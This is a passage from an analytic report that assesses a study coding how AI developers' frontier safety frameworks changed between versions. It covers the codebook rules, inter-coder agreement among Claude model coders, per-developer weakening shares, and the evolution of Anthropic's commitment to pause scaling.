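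There is no single correct size for a commitment. A reasonable test is to count parts of a promise as separate commitments if a developer could keep one while breaking another. By that test, Anthropic's audit plans were three commitments. Splitting gains and losses in the same way matters more than the size chosen. The safest procedure is for the coder to finalize the list of commitments from the earlier text before reading the later one, publish the list, and then repeat the calculation with coarser units. Later checks of the coding won't reveal a bad split if every coder receives the same list, as they did in Zhu's re-runs.

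### When the direction is unclear

The codebook works best when a change has an obvious direction, such as a longer interval or a weaker verb. Changes in precision are harder to code because precision is not one of its six dimensions.

A revision can make a rule more precise but narrower. In 2025, Microsoft screened any model that it expected might have frontier capabilities, as well as any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 computing operations. In 2026, it began relying on legal definitions and added a numerical rule for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The rule applies when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. This threshold leaves less room for discretion than the earlier test of what Microsoft expected. But a small amount of clever fine-tuning could greatly increase a model's abilities,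 and Microsoft no longer has to screen the resulting model unless one of the laws covers it. A coder following the codebook would record the narrower scope but have nowhere to record the gain in precision.

A revision can also make a rule both vaguer and broader. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used to apply to a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 of the framework covers "low to medium resourced actors" and requires only "additional expected harm at severe scale" in "reference scenarios". More actors fall under the new wording, and the help no longer has to be significant. However, the framework does not list the reference scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exclude anything the old wording covered. In other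 cases Zhu codes a loss of detail as a weakening, including when Google DeepMind dropped a number from its threshold for AI research. By that precedent, the change to the weapons threshold would count as mixed and therefore be coded as weakened, even though the threshold may now cover more models.

When Meta replaced its framework in March 2025, it changed the wording of one criterion for a catastrophic outcome, that it be "net new". The list of ways to be new had been introduced by "i.e.", which made it complete. Meta changed this to "e.g.", which made the items examples, so more outcomes might qualify. Zhu judged the change immaterial, but a coder could reasonably call it a wider scope.

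Corrections cause a different problem. Suppose a developer's threshold is a score of 80% on a multiple-choice biology exam, but harmless models turn out to pass and a dangerous one could fail. The developer replaces the exam with a practical laboratory task. Some models that used to cross the threshold no longer do, and others now cross it. The new threshold measures something different, so it is neither higher nor lower than the old one. Zhu's codebook has no code for this kind of change. The closest is "mixed", which would record the correction as a loss.

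A neutral code would solve this if coders used it sparingly. For each dimension, the coder can look for cases that only the old text covers and cases that only the new text covers. The dimension is weaker if the coder finds only the first kind and stronger if the coder finds only the second. It is neutral if the coder finds both, as with the biology exam, or if the wording is too vague to tell. A commitment is "mixed" only if it clearly gains on one dimension and clearly loses on another, like the incident report that reaches more people but arrives later. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold would be neutral, because the unclear effect of the reference scenarios could outweigh the clear gain on the actors dimension.

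The neutral code is for material changes only, so it must stay separate from "unchanged". A loss that the coder considers justified is still coded as a weakening, not as neutral. Microsoft's move to yearly discussions, for example, is a weakening even if yearly is often enough. If one of the two texts is unavailable, the commitment is coded as "missing", because the coder can't compare them.

Neutral changes should also stay in the published totals, with the result given as a range. Suppose a revision has ten weakened commitments, six strengthened and four neutral. The weakened share is 50% if none of the neutral changes actually weakened a commitment and 70% if all of them did. Dropping the four neutral changes would give 62.5%, which looks more exact than the evidence justifies.

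## How far coders agree

The codebook leaves much to judgment, so a weakening share means little unless a second coder would get roughly the same figure. The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Suppose a revision weakens 80 commitments and strengthens 20, and a coder gets the direction wrong at random in one case out of ten. That coder will record about 74 weakenings, of which 72 are real and 2 are misread strengthenings. Random mistakes therefore make a lopsided revision look more balanced than it is. A coder who tends to read vague changes as weakenings is a bigger problem, because those mistakes all raise the weakening share and coding more commitments won't cancel them out.

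### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases to which two coders give the same code, but two people coding at random would also agree some of the time. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff devised a statistic called alpha that allows for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the coders and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, follow Krippendorff in calling an alpha above 0.8 satisfactory and one below 0.67 poor.

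Suppose two coders each label ten changes as weakened or strengthened and disagree about two, so Dₒ is 0.2. Each coder labels five changes weakened and five strengthened, which makes ten codes of each kind. Whichever of these 20 codes is drawn at random, 10 of the remaining 19 are of the other kind, so Dₑ is 10/19, or 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53, which is 0.62.

Now suppose each coder calls nine changes weakened and one strengthened, but they pick different changes as the strengthened one. They still agree on eight of the ten changes, all of them weakened. But 18 of the 20 codes are "weakened", so two codes drawn at random would differ only 18.9% of the time. The coders differ on 20% of the changes, so alpha falls to 1 − 0.2/0.189, or about −0.06.

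The same thing happens with real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed on 88% of the texts in a study of fiscal policy, where alpha was 0.73. In a study of commercial issues, where few texts fell into the positive class, they agreed on 90% but alpha was 0.37. With so few positives, changing a single label can change alpha a lot, so researchers should publish the raw percentage agreement beside it.

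### The checks on Zhu's coding

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, helped Zhu with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually and found one error in a spot check of 45 of the rest. At that rate, about nine of the unreviewed codes would be wrong, but this is a rough estimate because it rests on a single error.

The same model then coded all 710 commitments three more times without access to the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any of these re-runs disagreed with the earlier codes, and had new instances of the model code them again blind. Two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also coded a sample of fifty. Each round of coding recorded whether a change was material, what happened to the commitment (its outcome code), and whether the developer's own account announced the change, partly announced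 it or left it out. The table gives the alphas. The last column covers only changes for which the developer published an account.

| Comparison | Commitments | Materiality | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs with one another | 710 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Blind re-coding with Zhu's re-examined codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with Zhu's final codes | 50 | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

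The re-runs show that the original outcome codes were not a chance result of one run, but they can't show that the codes are right, because a model that misreads a sentence once may misread it every time. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran two of Meta's Llama models ten times each on political statements, each model's answers were nearly identical across runs, but the models' alpha with human coders was at best about 0.56. Those models date from 2024 and are far weaker than Claude Fable 5.1, but a newer model can also be consistently wrong.

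Alpha for materiality is 0.43, lower than the other figures, mostly because of the skew described above. The blind coders agreed with Zhu on 93% of these codes. But about 93% of the disputed changes were material, so two codes drawn at random would differ only about 13% of the time. The actual disagreement of 7% is roughly half of that, which puts alpha a little under 0.5. The 0.78 for outcome is respectable, given that Zhu had selected these commitments because coders disagreed about them. Zhu reviewed the 92 commitments that still had a disagreement and changed 37 of them.

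On the sample of fifty, the other two models matched Zhu's outcome codes closely, but their weakening shares were 78% and 77%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes for the same commitments. Changing the coder therefore moved the share by seven or eight points, while Zhu's confidence interval extends only five points either side of the overall figure of 75%. That interval covers only statistical uncertainty, so a wider range is reasonable.

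Agreement on announcements was lower, at about 0.6, mostly because coders drew the line between "announced" and "partly announced" in different places. A clearer rule might help. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook with firmer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

### How far the headline figures moved

The weakening share fell from 77% to 75% after Zhu re-examined the disputed commitments. The disclosure figures were much less stable. The share of changes that the developer's account left out entirely fell from 53% to 30%, because Zhu recoded many of them as partly announced.

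The change in codes also removed one apparent finding, that narrative announcements left more changes undisclosed than itemised changelogs did. In a standard test, the p-value for this difference rose from 0.041 under the earlier codes, just inside the usual cut-off of 0.05, to 0.10 under the final codes. The difference was never significant in Zhu's preferred test, which allows for changes clustering within revisions.

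When models do the coding, results near a cut-off are generally the least reliable. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even the best models' labels led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses tested, and the error rate approached 70% for results close to the cut-off.

The weakening share is much further from the point where the conclusion would change. Zhu counts 230 losses among 306 changes to existing commitments, so 77 of those losses would have to be miscoded strengthenings for the share to fall to half. The re-examination and the later review changed only 43 outcome codes, and some of those changes just replaced one kind of loss with another, such as "removed" with "weakened". Only a large and one-sided bias could overturn the finding that most changes were losses.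 The checks would not have revealed such a bias if all the coders shared it.

### What agreement between models leaves open

The coders could well share a bias. Every coder in these checks was a Claude model, and no human coded independently of Zhu. Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework supplies 117 of the 306 changes. Claude might be lenient towards its maker or overcorrect, and comparing one Claude model with another is a poor way to detect either.

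Using models from several companies would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. Coming from the same company raised that figure by only about two percentage points. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

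Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models code the same texts as the three humans. In the seven studies where the humans agreed best, their average alpha with one another was 0.61. Excluding the oldest model, the models' alphas with the humans ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Models and humans also tended to struggle with the same texts. This makes it more likely that human coders would broadly confirm Zhu's results, but these tasks were yes-or-no questions about single texts, whereas Zhu's coders had to find a commitment's counterpart in a second long document and then choose among several outcomes.

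Zhu also wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. In the first review, Zhu changed 56 announcement codes, 46 of them from "silent" to "partly announced". Those 46 changes made the developers look better, which is some reassurance that Zhu was fair. But Zhu could settle disputes fairly and still be applying a lopsided rule, such as the one that codes every mixed change as weakened. Coders who follow the same codebook will reproduce its slant.

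### Lessons from coding party manifestos

Political scientists have argued about similar problems for years. The Comparative Manifesto Project codes parties' election programmes to track their policy positions over time, and many researchers rely on its data. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) report in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* that nearly every manifesto had been coded only once, by a single coder. They asked trained coders to code sample manifestos, compared the results with the project's official codings, and concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem".

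In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge defend the data as robust and valid across many uses. They argue that one of two existing estimates of its random error greatly overstated the data's reliability, while the other understated it. Their defence is stronger for random error, which tends to average out in a large dataset, than for errors that consistently run in one direction.

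Mikhaylov and colleagues also recommended simplifying the coding scheme, which would be easy to do for safety frameworks. Weakened and removed commitments both count as losses, so a researcher could reduce the outcome codes to loss, gain and no change. Calculating alpha for these three categories would test the weakening share more directly than the alphas Zhu reports for the full set of codes.

Manifesto research also shows why coders shouldn't know whose text they are reading. For *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos, with party names attached at random. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if it was labeled as coming from the Greens, and they seemed to rely on the party name most when the wording was ambiguous. When Vallejo Vera and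 Driggers repeated the experiment with language models, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" code by about 46 percentage points, compared with 22 for the human coders.

The name "Anthropic" above an ambiguous sentence could sway a coder who has read news stories about the company abandoning its pledge to pause. Zhu's re-coding was blind only to the earlier codes. The models were given the documents themselves, which showed which company had written each text and which version came first.

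### A more convincing check

The standard advice on codes made by models, given in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023), is that at least two experts and the model should code the same texts from the same codebook. The researcher can use some of those texts to refine the instructions, but must judge the model on the others. Models are much better now, but the advice still applies, because a result from 14 political science tasks doesn't establish how well a model compares safety frameworks.

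For safety frameworks, two people who had no part in the study should do the coding. They could practise on the six version pairs that Zhu did not trace. An assistant would first remove company names, dates, version numbers and changelogs, and replace telltale terms such as "AI Safety Level" with neutral ones. The coders would then see the two passages in each pair in random order, labelled A and B, and say which one binds the developer more. For example, a coder comparing Microsoft's two intervals for discussing its framework would say that "every six months" is stricter than "at least every twelve months". Someone would look up the order of the versions only after that judgement, find that the six-month interval came first, and record a weakening.

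This blinding won't be perfect, because a reference to a 2026 law shows which text is later, and a language model might recognise a famous policy even with the names removed. Human coders who have never read the frameworks are less likely to recognise one. A separate team would need to code the announcements, because nobody can check a developer's account of a revision without knowing which version is new.

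Agreement among human coders doesn't prove that their coding is good. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), humans and models coded teachers' messages to an AI platform. The models agreed with the humans much less than the humans agreed with one another. Yet an expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For several codes, the expert rejected the reading that the humans had agreed on. The same method would suit disputes over how to code changes to safety frameworks. A lawyer with no stake in the hypothesis could see both proposed codes for a change, without learning who or what produced them, and pick the better one or reject both.

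Human coders could start with the sample of fifty that Zhu has released with its instructions, but it is too small to settle much. On announcements, for example, only 33 of the fifty were usable, and the 95% interval for one model's alpha ran from 0.30 to 0.82. A better sample would include all 76 strengthened commitments, about as many losses, and some of the roughly 230 commitments coded as unchanged, to check for any changes the models missed. This sample would overrepresent strengthenings, so the researcher would have to weight the results to the original proportions before calculating a corrected weakening share.

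## What the counts show across developers

When developers changed an existing commitment, they usually made it weaker. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and found 306 existing commitments that had changed materially. The developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, a weakening share of 75% (95% confidence interval 70% to 80%), and strengthened the other 76. They also added 173 commitments, which the weakening share excludes.

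Revisions changed 306 of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions: 230 lost something and 76 became stronger. The other 230 stayed the same. As shares of all 536, that is about 43% that lost something, 14% that became stronger and 43% that did not change.

Outright deletion was fairly rare. Zhu breaks down the 187 losses in the eight revisions that the developer explained publicly. In 148 cases, a weaker form of the commitment stayed in the framework. Another 31 commitments disappeared, and eight moved elsewhere.

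### Results for each revision

The second column gives the number of commitments in the earlier version, including those that did not change.

| Revision | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
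| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |
| xAI 10 Feb to 20 Feb 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| xAI Feb to Aug 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% |
| xAI Aug to Dec 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
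| xAI Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% |
| Total | 536 | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% |

The strengthened column adds up to 77, one more than the stated total implies. The discrepancy is in Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0, for which Zhu's main table lists 24 changes to existing commitments and a later table lists 23. Zhu may have coded a sentence that was new in version 3.0 as strengthening an older commitment. That would also explain why the 536 earlier commitments and 173 additions add up to 709, although the study coded 710. The overall share is 75% with either total.

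Losses outnumber gains in nine of the twelve revisions. The nine are Anthropic's two revisions, the only revision each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Naver, Google DeepMind's move to version 3.0, and three of xAI's four. One of xAI's three hardly counts, because xAI changed only one commitment between its two drafts of February 2025.

Of the three exceptions, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is the clearest case of a company tightening its existing commitments, with ten strengthened and six weakened, removed or relocated. xAI's December 2025 revision also leans towards tightening, but it changed only four existing commitments. Meta's 2026 revision is close to even, and reclassifying one of its 13 strengthened commitments as weakened would produce a tie. It also added 57 commitments, which is a third of all additions in the study and more than Meta's earlier framework contained. Whether that many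 additions should change the verdict on Meta depends on how one combines gains with losses.

The weakening share can also make very different revisions look alike. Microsoft and Naver have similar shares, at 69% and 73%. But Microsoft left 27 of its 40 commitments unchanged, while Naver left only two of 17. (Naver's figures are shaky anyway, because only a summary of its 2024 framework is public.)

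These results fit the erosion hypothesis better than the ratchet hypothesis, since gains outnumbered losses in only three revisions. But erosion also requires the losses to continue and to last. Among the three developers with more than one traced revision, only Anthropic loosened heavily every time. Google DeepMind's share fell from 74% to 38%, and xAI's went from 63% to 25% and then to 71%. Pairwise counts can't show whether later versions restored what earlier ones had lost.

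### How much depends on one developer or one rule

Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 losses, so the overall result may mostly reflect Anthropic. Zhu checked this by recalculating the weakening share with each developer left out in turn. The share falls to 67% without Anthropic and 73% without OpenAI, stays at 75% without Microsoft or Naver, and rises to 78% without Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

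The majority does not depend on any single developer, but Anthropic and OpenAI raise it considerably. Without those two, 97 of the 157 remaining changes are losses, or 62%. The plain average of the seven developers' individual shares, which also limits the influence of the longest frameworks, is 71%.

Large revisions also leaned more towards weakening than small ones did. The five that changed at least 27 existing commitments each have a combined weakening share of 83%, compared with 58% for the other seven. The overall figure of 75% counts every change equally, so it mostly reflects the few large revisions that made most of the changes.

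The coding rules have less effect. The share is 70% without mixed changes and still 75% without relocations, of which there are only eight.

Zhu presents the confidence interval as showing roughly how much the share could have varied by chance if the process that produced these revisions had run again. This is a weaker guarantee than a poll's margin of error, because Zhu did not draw the 306 changes at random from a larger set.

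The 306 changes also aren't independent, although the formula for the interval assumes they are. A single decision to restructure a policy can weaken dozens of commitments at once, as probably happened with Anthropic's version 3.0. Treating each revision as the independent unit gives a rough interval of 63% to 88%, which is more than twice as wide but still well above half.

### Before and after California's law

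California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhu compared the six revisions before that date with the six after it and found that the share of changes that weakened the frameworks fell from 78% (113 of 144) to 72% (117 of 162). These data aren't enough to show that the law made developers more reluctant to loosen their frameworks.

The main problem is that the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI's revision (a 94% share) is in the earlier group, and Meta's (46%) is in the later one. Microsoft and Naver also appear only in the later group. OpenAI has no later revision to count partly because it addressed the new rules in a separate document, published in May 2026, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

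Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have revisions on both sides of the date. For these three combined, the weakening share rose from 74% to 78%, so the apparent improvement reverses when the comparison is limited to them. Anthropic's share rose from 82% to 93% and xAI's from 59% to 71%, while Google DeepMind's fell by about half.

The cut-off date is also rather arbitrary. xAI published its December 2025 framework two days before the law took effect, so it falls in the earlier group, although xAI may well have written it with the law in mind. There is also no strong reason to expect the law to change the direction of revisions, because it still allows a developer to weaken a commitment if the developer publishes and justifies the change.

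Any effect of the law should be easier to see in how fully developers disclose their changes. But xAI has never published an account of what it changed, which leaves even fewer revisions to compare, three from before the date and five from after. The share of material changes that developers did not fully identify was 60% before and 67% after. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in both groups. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. There are too few revisions to separate the effect of a law from the habits of particular companies or from other changes in the industry over the same months.

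### Losses and gains in developers' own accounts

Developers described their gains more clearly than their losses. Across the eight revisions with a published account, developers failed to fully identify 130 of 187 losses (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthened commitments (52%). In an extreme case, Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 fully identified eight of the ten gains and none of the six losses. But the overall gap depends on how one treats partial announcements, which mention a type of commitment without saying what happened to it. For example, Google DeepMind said that version 3.0 "sharpened" its capability definitions, although one of them had lost its only number. If partial announcements count as disclosure, which Zhu calls the lenient reading, developers left out 33% of losses and 30% of gains, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So developers were about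 equally likely to leave out a loss or a gain entirely, but more likely to describe a loss vaguely. This narrower finding also needs some caution, because coders agreed least about the codes it depends on.

### Revisions missing from the counts

Six revisions are missing altogether. One is Google DeepMind's first, from version 1.0 to 2.0. The other five are Anthropic's, and for four of them the company published a marked-up text showing every edit.

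Zhu traced Anthropic's remaining marked-up revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, but left it out of the totals. Of the 61 commitments in that comparison, 56 were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new. Anthropic called the update minor and said that neither of its two main changes significantly altered the policy's substance. That is compatible with the coding, since a commitment can become only slightly weaker. Adding this revision to the totals would leave the weakening share at about 75%.

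Anthropic's summaries suggest that the five untraced revisions moved in both directions. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions this removal, but the summary on the company's policy page omits it. Version 2.2 loosened a security standard. Version 3.2 mostly tightened oversight, for instance by requiring regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust and letting the trust approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

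Version 3.3 is harder to judge. It revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but that wording leaves unclear whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross.

Version 3.4 clearly tightens some requirements and loosens others. Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed material from the public version of a risk report. But it no longer has to share the complete report with all staff who have regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees. A report can also describe the company's models and activities as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

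In the same version, Anthropic clarifies that its threshold for automated AI research would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors kept the overall rate constant or slowing. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. A coder would probably record this as a narrower trigger, even if it is what Anthropic always meant.

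None of this is likely to overturn the main result. To bring the weakening share down to half, the missing revisions would have to contain about 154 strengthened commitments and no losses, and no traced revision has more than 13 strengthened commitments.

Future revisions could change the results for individual companies much more. OpenAI's 94% comes from its April 2025 revision alone, so the rewrite that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports could change its record a good deal. These results also don't show whether the five developers with only one version would loosen their frameworks.

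### What equal weighting hides

These totals give every change the same weight. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in 2024, and Microsoft started discussing its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Each counts as one loss, though hardly anyone would say that the two matter equally.

Meta's revision shows how misleading these counts can be. Meta is one of the three exceptions, with slightly more gains than losses. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit's reviewers grade AI companies on safety, lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can make many small improvements and still weaken the promise people care about most.

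Weighting changes by importance would address this, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a reader who disliked the result could choose others. Reporting the direction of change separately for each type of commitment would be more useful. Zhu gives the number of material changes in each category, including additions. Governance has the most, with 86 of 480, followed by triggers and mitigation measures with 69 each. Consequences has 60, and third-party involvement has only 20.

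Zhu's tables don't break down the changes by category and direction together. Such a breakdown would be a fairly direct test of whether process commitments have replaced hard ones. If they have, the losses should be concentrated among triggers and consequences, and the additions among governance and disclosure. Zhu has released the coding sheet, so anyone could run this test. It would still be imperfect, because a promise about consequences can be vague and a promise about governance can be quite firm.

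### What to compare 75% with

Whether a weakening share of 75% is high depends on what share one would expect from a healthy revision process. Half is not an obvious neutral point because, as Zhu notes, no theory predicts that gains and losses should balance.

There are even reasons to expect losses to outnumber gains in a share calculated this way. A commitment that says "will" already uses the strongest verb, so a change of verb can only weaken it, though it can still gain in other ways, such as by covering more models. A company that wants to promise more will often write a new sentence, which a coder will usually record as an addition, and the share ignores additions. First versions may also contain promises that turn out to be impractical, and corrections to these will mostly count as losses.

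The best way to find out how much of the 75% comes from such effects would be to code revisions of other safety standards under the same rules. Zhu had no such comparison group. Aviation and nuclear power standards would be good candidates because they have longer histories of revision and the consequences of weakening them are better understood.

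## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Zhu counts Anthropic's promise to pause as one of 73 commitments in the company's first policy, but Anthropic called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. Anthropic has also published more policy versions than any other developer, so this promise has the longest revision history.

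### Version 1.0: pause or delay

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more powerful models before it could follow the safety procedures for them. It grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels, with stricter controls for more capable models. If a model needed level 3 security and Anthropic had only reached level 2, the company had to pause or delay until its security reached level 3.

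Catching up could be hard. Anthropic wrote that complying with the higher levels was "not just a procedural matter". It might have to show that testers had tried and failed to draw catastrophic behaviour out of a model, not just promise to run the tests. It might also need affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which it thought was generally impossible to produce at the time. Anthropic therefore accepted that a pause might last until someone made a research breakthrough.

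The promise still had weaknesses. Anthropic judged its own compliance, and "and/or" left it some choice between stopping training and holding back a release. Anthropic could also envisage loosening its restrictions substantially in an emergency, in consultation with governments, for example if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe looked imminent.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: interim measures

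The change was not apparent from the opening of version 2.0, from October 2024. Anthropic described its policy there as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it kept that sentence in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

Anthropic changed what it had to do when a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could now approve interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. These could be faster or simpler than the required safeguards but had to give the same level of assurance. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw a released model or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights.

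Deleting a model is harsher than pausing, but it was also less likely, because the same two executives decided whether an interim measure was good enough. Before an ordinary deployment, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, this requirement did not apply to interim measures.

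A firmer promise to pause remained for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, if a model needed level 3 security that wasn't yet in place, Anthropic still would not train an equally or more capable model. It would monitor new models during pretraining and pause if one became as capable as the existing model. The trigger and the action were clear, although outsiders can't observe a pretraining run.

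Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic would determine when it needed stronger safeguards. Under version 1.0, Anthropic automatically had to apply stricter standards to a model that could copy itself and adapt on its own. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, justified level 3 precautions. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It replaced a sixfold safety margin with informal estimates.

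The promise had also come to depend on what other companies did. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI and press the US government to regulate.

### Version 3.0: plans and recommendations

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. That timing fits the erosion hypothesis, but a company that could no longer measure its thresholds well would also have a good reason to rewrite them.

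The core of version 3.0 is a table of four dangerous capabilities. For each one, Anthropic lists the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

For AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, the two lists differ greatly. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including top-tier states and the company's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably take the second-highest level of security on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and scan the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment, improve its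 red-teaming, and publish what it finds. Some of this work is demanding, but the plans include no condition under which Anthropic would have to stop.

Anthropic promises more for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendation to the industry. It also expects to meet its recommendation on sabotage by AI systems. For novel weapons, it promises to apply its existing protections more widely but does not say that it expects to meet its recommendation.

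Anthropic says it separated the lists because one company can't make AI safe by itself. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

### When Anthropic would still delay

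What remains of the promise to pause is in Appendix A, which covers only "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
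- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

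Suppose that Anthropic builds a highly capable model and can't show that the risk is contained, while a competitor with poor safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. It gave a similar situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to pause unless the emergency exception applied.

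Uncertainty also makes a pause less likely, because neither promise takes effect unless Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

The promises to delay also no longer apply to weapons capabilities alone. Under version 2.2, a model that could help make biological weapons might need level 3 security, and Anthropic promised to pause pretraining until that security was ready. Under version 3.0, the same model would trigger a delay only if it could also speed up AI research enough to count as highly capable.

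### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

In April 2026, Anthropic added a passage to Appendix A about pausing in circumstances that the appendix doesn't otherwise cover. Under the wording in version 3.4, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases to make its models safer. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That is correct, so the passage adds little. On Zhu's ladder of obligation, "consider" is only one rung above recommending something to others.

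The changes to the definition of a highly capable model matter more. In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced its test of compressed progress with two alternatives. Its models would meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also meet it if AI plausibly doubled the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective compute by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

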